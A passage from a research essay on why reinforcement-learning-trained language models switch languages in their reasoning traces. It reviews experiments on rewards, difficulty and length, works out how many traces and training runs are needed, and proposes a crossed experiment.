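Two of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base and gemma-3-1b-it, provide an accidental test. In a few languages, they kept reasoning in the language of the question even though the reward favoured English, and they did about as well there as the copies rewarded for using that language. They improved further only in the languages where they switched to English, so the benefit seems to come from reasoning in English and not from the reward itself.

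The study also varied the language of the questions used in reinforcement learning, which the table does not show. When models trained to reason in a single language were given questions in languages they had not trained on, they used the training language for 51 per cent of their responses, the language of the question for 35 per cent and English for 9 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore give a model a new default language. That might explain why models often reasoned mainly in Chinese when given questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, if their developers trained them on many Chinese questions.

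The best evidence for the difficulty explanation is the run in which adding harder Korean problems to the training moved Qwen2.5-1.5B from Korean into English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that the change carried over to general-knowledge questions. On these questions, the model wrote 71.6 per cent of its words in Korean after training on easy problems alone, and 23.4 per cent after training on both easy and harder ones. Its accuracy was 31.5 per cent after the first training and 33.4 per cent after the second. The harder problems also brought new subject matter, so difficulty was not quite the only change.

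The next table places these experiments by the factor they varied.

| What changed | Experiments | Reinforcement learning afterwards | Language of the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Wang, Li and colleagues; *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*; *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* | No | Not measured |
| Pretraining text | Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues | Yes | Not measured, only the format |
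| Tokenizer | *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*; *TokSuite* | No | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning examples | Li, Li and colleagues | Only after the six-language examples | Main language |
| Language reward | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*; Li, Li and colleagues; Dobler and colleagues | Yes | Main language or share of words |
| Division by length in GRPO | Liu and colleagues | Yes | Not measured |
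| Difficulty | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Yes | Share of words |

The table has no separate row for the length penalty. Li, Li and colleagues penalised overlong responses in all their reinforcement-learning runs, so their results can't show what effect the penalty had.

### How many traces and how many runs

Suppose that an experiment compares two trained models and counts the traces that mix languages. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real difference four times out of five, and a 5 per cent significance level, meaning that they would report a difference one time in twenty if there was none. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of traces needed from each model is about

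$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. To tell R1-Zero's 10.9 per cent from R1's 27.1 per cent takes about 90 traces from each, so the 500 that Li and colleagues used were plenty. To tell 25 per cent from 30 per cent takes about 1,250.

These numbers are enough to show that two particular models differ. They are not enough to show that a change in training caused the difference, because two runs with identical settings can also end up different. If chance alone decides the outcome, mixing that starts at 25 per cent, as in Tina, takes over in a quarter of runs. The chance that two identical runs end at opposite extremes is then

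$$2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

If a researcher gave one of these runs a new tokenizer that had no effect, they would still find a very large difference more than a third of the time. Collecting more traces would only make the difference look more certain.

The proper unit is therefore the training run. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs with the same settings, *m* the number of traces from each run, *p* the average share that mix and Δ the difference to detect, the number of runs needed for each setting is about

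$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(s^2 + \dfrac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

Published studies do not give a value of *s* for language mixing. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs was between 1 and 4 percentage points. Mixing may vary more because the reward does not act on it directly, so 8 points is a reasonable guess. With 500 traces from each run and an average share of 20 per cent, the formula gives four runs per setting to detect a difference of 16.2 points, like the one between R1-Zero and R1. Correcting for the small number of runs raises this to six. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 42 runs per setting, and even unlimited traces from each run would reduce that only to about 40.

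Dobler and colleagues trained each combination only once, as did Li, Li and colleagues. A single run can still be convincing if its result is unlikely to have happened by chance. The model that Li, Li and colleagues rewarded for correctness alone started with 99.4 per cent of its traces in the requested language. If nothing had favoured English, the chance of English taking over completely would have been about 0.6 per cent.

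### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment tries every combination of several factors, so each run provides evidence about all of them. Qwen3-1.7B-Base would be a suitable model because it is small and open, and because Dobler and colleagues found that the Qwen3 base models already reason in the language of the question some of the time. The questions should be in Russian, because reasoning in English would use far fewer tokens and a program can easily tell the two scripts apart.

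The experiment would vary three things:

- **Fine-tuning examples.** Half of the runs start from worked solutions entirely in Russian. The other half start from the same solutions with English words in fixed places, chosen so that the English saves no tokens.
- **Length penalty.** Half of the runs lose a little reward for each token in a right answer. Wrong answers get nothing, whatever their length.
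- **Difficulty.** Half of the runs train on problems that the model solves about 90 per cent of the time, and half on problems that it solves about 10 per cent of the time.

Difficulty has to be set relative to the model and kept constant as the model improves. Dobler and colleagues used a program that generates new problems in 14 languages, including Russian, and adjusts their difficulty to the model's recent success rate. With eight responses to each question and a 90 per cent success rate on easy questions, all eight would be right for 43 per cent of the easy questions (0.9⁸) and almost none of the hard ones. When all eight are right, only length would affect the advantages.

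Before reinforcement learning, the researchers should check that the models trained on purely Russian examples still write some English, because training can't reinforce English that never appears. Dobler and colleagues rewarded a language only if the original model used it in at least 2.5 per cent of its traces. At that rate, a group of eight responses has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such trace (1 − 0.975⁸). The researchers could also draw many responses per problem and look for English in any of them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws many responses in this way to estimate which solutions a base model can reach.

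Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations. Running each combination four times takes 32 runs, with 16 at each setting of any one factor. Under the same assumptions as before, and with a correction for sample size, the experiment could detect a difference of about 8.5 points between the two settings of a factor. Testing whether the length penalty matters more on easy problems than on hard ones requires comparing two differences, each based on half as many runs, so that effect would have to be about 17 points to be detected.

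If each model trained for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question, as in the runs by Dobler and colleagues, the models would write about 8.2 million responses in total. A well-equipped laboratory could do this, since Dobler and colleagues trained more than 100 models, some of them much larger.

After training, each model would answer the same 500 new problems, with ordinary sampling instead of greedy decoding. If imitation is the main cause, English should appear mostly in the runs with mixed examples and in the same places as in those examples. If selection is the main cause, English should increase regardless of which examples the run started from, and it should increase most on hard problems. If saving tokens is the main cause, extra English should appear in runs with a length penalty, especially on easy problems and at words that are shorter in English.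 If the reward merely permits mixing, runs with identical settings should differ from one another about as much as runs with different settings.

The experiment does not vary pretraining or the pivot language. A second round could replace Qwen3 with the TokSuite models or with models pretrained on different data mixtures, if those models can solve the problems. The pivot account would still need a separate test on the trained models' hidden states.

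### What closed models prevent

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a closed model, because they don't have its base model to retrain or its checkpoints to compare.

They can still change the language and difficulty of the questions and count how often the model switches. This tests when the model switches, but not why training left it with the habit. Even the count may be unreliable, because o1's users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning instead of the trace itself. The summary could add a foreign phrase or leave one out.

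Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does. The illegible GPT-5 passage in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* came to light when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the model. The passage shows that strange text occurs, but like the Trinkets trace, it fits too many explanations to tell them apart. A developer could provide much better evidence without releasing the model by publishing the share of traces that mix languages at successive checkpoints of several training runs, and stating when, if ever, it added a language reward.
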